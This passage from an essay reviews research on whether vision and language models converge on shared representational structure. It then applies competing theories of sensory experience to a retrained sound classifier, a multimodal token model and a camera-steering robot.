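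To test the idea, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others whose internal states in a vision model were closest to its own. They did the same for the captions with a language model. The score is the average share of these ten neighbours that match between the two models. It is 1 if all the neighbours match, and unrelated models would score about 0.01.

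Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, meaning that fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the low score reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences still to explain.

Their theoretical argument is about things that occur together. Some networks learn to make the similarity between two items *a* and *b* approximately equal to

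log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*))] + a constant,

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that the items occur near each other and *P*(*a*) and *P*(*b*) are their separate probabilities. Suppose, for example, that red and orange each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 2%. By chance they would appear together in only 1%, so the fraction is 2 and its logarithm is positive. If every event had exactly one picture and one description, these probabilities would be the same in pictures and in text, and both kinds of network would learn the same similarities.

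Huh and colleagues found that language models arrange colours roughly as humans do, as does a map based on which colours occur together in photographs. But they acknowledge that real pictures and descriptions do not correspond one to one. Touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour, and no picture straightforwardly conveys a belief in freedom of speech.

### Matching pictures to words without examples

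If the structures are similar enough, distances alone should be enough to match pictures to words. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried this with ten object categories. For each category, they averaged a vision model's states for the photographs and a language model's states for the descriptions. They then removed the information about which averages belonged together and searched for the pairing that best preserved the distances. Kawakita and colleagues applied the same principle to colours.

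Ten categories of photographs can be paired with ten descriptions in 3,628,800 ways, and a random pairing gets 10% right on average. The best combinations of models got 80% right on one set of photographs and 100% on another. The vision model in these combinations, DINOv2, had learned from images without captions, so it could not have learned the pairings from text. In a harder test, the researchers grouped the photographs automatically instead of using category labels, and the best combination gave 51.1% of photographs the right label.

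These results are impressive, but cats and aeroplanes are easy to tell apart by their relations to other things. For larger sets, Schnaus and colleagues chose the categories on which the two models already agreed most, and accuracy still fell as the sets grew. They also point out that symmetry can make several pairings equally good. Evenly spaced rings of hues and notes create the same difficulty for structuralists.

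### Neighbours, distances and fine detail

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) question how much structure the models share. They point out that some measures give even unrelated networks a score above zero, and that this score rises with network size. Deeper networks also have more layers to compare, so the best match between layers is more likely to be high by chance. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairs of pictures and captions many times and calculated how far the real score exceeded what shuffling could produce.

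Without the correction, a measure of overall geometry had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability. The correction reduced that correlation to 0.45, but the correlation for agreement about nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the models converge on which items are near each other, but not on how far apart they are.

Even the agreement about neighbours depends on how many pictures are in the collection. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection from 1,024 pairs to 15 million, and the agreement score for a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, the nearest match to a photograph of a car may just be any other car. In a large one, the vision model's nearest match may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption about the same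 make. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections, so the increase in size alone does not explain the fall.

When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours, agreement between pictures and text stayed stable. They conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the detail differently. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words. Beyond that length, agreement between vision and language models on the full order of similarities was still only 51–58% of the agreement among vision models. Details missing from the captions are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

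*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found agreement beyond nearest neighbours. The study joined all the items in each model with the shortest possible network of links, and better models shared more of these links. Agreement was much weaker when the links also had to have similar lengths. Under a lenient rule, which still counted a link as half if it was twice as long in one model as in the other, 83% of the original agreement remained. Only 5.5% remained under a rule that gave a link 37% of its weight if the lengths differed by 1%. That rule is so strict that the fall means little by itself. The more important result is that stricter rules also weakened the tendency for better models to agree more.

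The most recent reply, *From Plato to Aristotle* by Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), argues that these studies disagree partly because they set different standards for agreement. Two models can share nearest neighbours without sharing distances, but not the other way round. Shi and colleagues also found that Gröger's correction can remove a real trend. In one family of language models, it changed the trend in overall geometry from 0.68 to −0.85. The trend kept its direction when they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, so they consider convergence in overall geometry an open question. They also show that about 88% of the shared links You and colleagues found join an item to its nearest neighbour, so most of those links are not independent evidence of wider agreement.

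*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but reports no consensus about what the models are converging on.

### Can shared structure mark a sense?

If a language model that has never received a picture places cats near dogs and far from aeroplanes, as a vision model does, that arrangement cannot be what makes a state visual. The circular arrangement of hues cannot be either, for the same reason. Shared structure could still be necessary for seeing. Spatial structure may be, for example, even though touch has it too. But to explain the difference between seeing and hearing, a structuralist needs some structure that the two do not share.

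Koepke found that fine similarities between items are consistent among vision models and among language models, but much less consistent between the two groups. Researchers might therefore be able to use these similarities to tell whether a network with its labels removed had learned from photographs or text.

This would not yet distinguish sight from hearing. Koepke and colleagues also compared sound with text, and agreement again fell as the collection grew, but a structuralist needs a comparison of sound with pictures. Fine differences also exist within a single sense, such as those between people with red-green colour blindness and people with typical vision. A structuralist therefore has to explain which differences separate the senses and which only separate one way of seeing from another, and none of these measures distinguishes the two kinds.

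### What the rest of the system does with a structure

Paßler and Doerig argue that the missing information is in the computational context, meaning where the activity comes from and what later processes do with it, and not in the structure itself. Their example is a flat map with two axes. In one part of a brain, the axes might run from red to green and from blue to yellow. In another, they might run from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to excited. The two maps could have the same shape, so you couldn't tell from either map alone whether it was about colour or emotion.

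They also require later processes to use the similarities. Suppose an area responds to orange in nearly the same way as to red, but the next stage passes on only the strongest signal. After that stage, orange differs from red as much as it does from blue, so the similarities researchers measured in the area don't affect what the person reports. The area could match the colour ring perfectly and still not be what gives colour experience its structure.

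By the same reasoning, Paßler and Doerig conclude that the spatial layout of cells cannot be the structure behind experience. If someone moved a nerve cell but left all its connections and responses intact, the rest of the brain would carry on as before. Their argument leaves open whether the kind of circuit matters.

The sound classifier's computational context favours classing its processing as hearing, because the layers that once helped to name photographs now receive spectrograms and help to name sounds. The final layer gives graded scores, so similar states tend to produce similar scores, but a user who keeps only the top label discards most of that information.

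The appeal to context creates a problem for structuralists. If a map is about colour partly because its signals come from the eyes, then similarities alone don't explain what it is about. A structuralist could count the links to inputs and actions as part of a larger structure. However, nobody has shown that an account of what a state represents also explains what it is like to be in that state.

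### Three artificial systems

The table applies the four candidate answers to the sound classifier, a model that handles several kinds of data, and a robot that steers its own camera. Huh and colleagues mention GPT-4V, Gemini and LLaVA as early models that process pictures and text together. The model in the table also takes sound, and it converts everything into one stream of tokens, small pieces of data in a common format. All the verdicts assume that the system has experience, and they are inferred from the four answers rather than taken from their defenders.

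| Candidate answer | Sound classifier trained first on photographs | Model with one stream of tokens | Robot steering its own camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical location, restated as the part of the system that is active | Visual-like, if the layers keep the character of their first task | Neither, if the same layers process every kind of token | Undetermined, because its circuits have no earlier kind of experience to keep |
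| Source of input | Auditory-like, because the signals begin as sound | Visual-like for pictures, auditory-like for sounds, neither for text | Visual-like, because the camera responds to light |
| Sensorimotor contingencies | Neither, because it cannot act on the recording | Neither, if it receives only finished files | Visual-like, if it has learned how its movements change the view |
| Relational structure | Undetermined, because good labelling does not reveal which similarities the network uses | Undetermined, because pictures and sounds may share broad categories but differ in detail | Undetermined, because it may have the spatial structure of sight without human colour relations |

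The four answers lead to four different verdicts on the sound classifier. The verdict based on location is the least secure, because retraining may have changed the layers so much that their original task no longer matters. Someone who thinks the kind of circuit matters would have to say how much a circuit can change before it counts as a different kind, as with the partly visual circuits in the ferrets' auditory cortex.

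Researchers could do more to settle what relational structure implies about the network. In a spectrogram, a steady tone is a horizontal line, a click is the same shape turned upright, and two pure tones an octave apart are horizontal lines at different heights. Researchers could measure how similarly the network represents these sounds before and after retraining. If a tone and its octave became more alike than tones slightly less than an octave apart, as they are for people, the network would have acquired some of the structure of hearing. Researchers would also have to check that its later layers used those similarities, as Paßler and Doerig require.

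The model with one stream of tokens is harder to classify because its layers process pictures and sounds together. On Paßler and Doerig's account, the two could still differ if later layers used them differently, for example by treating position in a picture as a place and position in a recording as a time. The sensorimotor classification would also change if the model could aim a camera or choose which part of a picture to enlarge, since its actions would then affect its input.

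O'Regan and colleagues would require that the robot move its camera and that sudden changes in the picture grab its attention. In their view, people's sense of where their limbs are depends on movement but does not grab attention, which is why it does not feel like seeing or hearing. A robot that steered its camera but never interrupted its plans when something moved would have the same limitation. The robot would also need some practical knowledge that it was exploring, so a camera turning on a timer would not be enough. O'Regan and colleagues cite mathematical work showing that an organism could discover the extent of its own body and the three dimensions of space from the way its input depends on movement, so a robot might learn these without an engineer programming them in.

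Suppose an engineer turned the robot's camera picture into sound with the vOICe, played the sound to a microphone and converted the recording into a spectrogram, as was done for the sound classifier. The spectrogram would roughly reproduce the original picture. Apart from the delay and some lost detail, the robot's later processing and the way its input changed as it moved could be the same as before. Location, sensorimotor contingencies and relational structure would then give no reason to change the verdict. Someone who thinks the source matters would have to decide whether the robot's signals now come from a camera or from a microphone.
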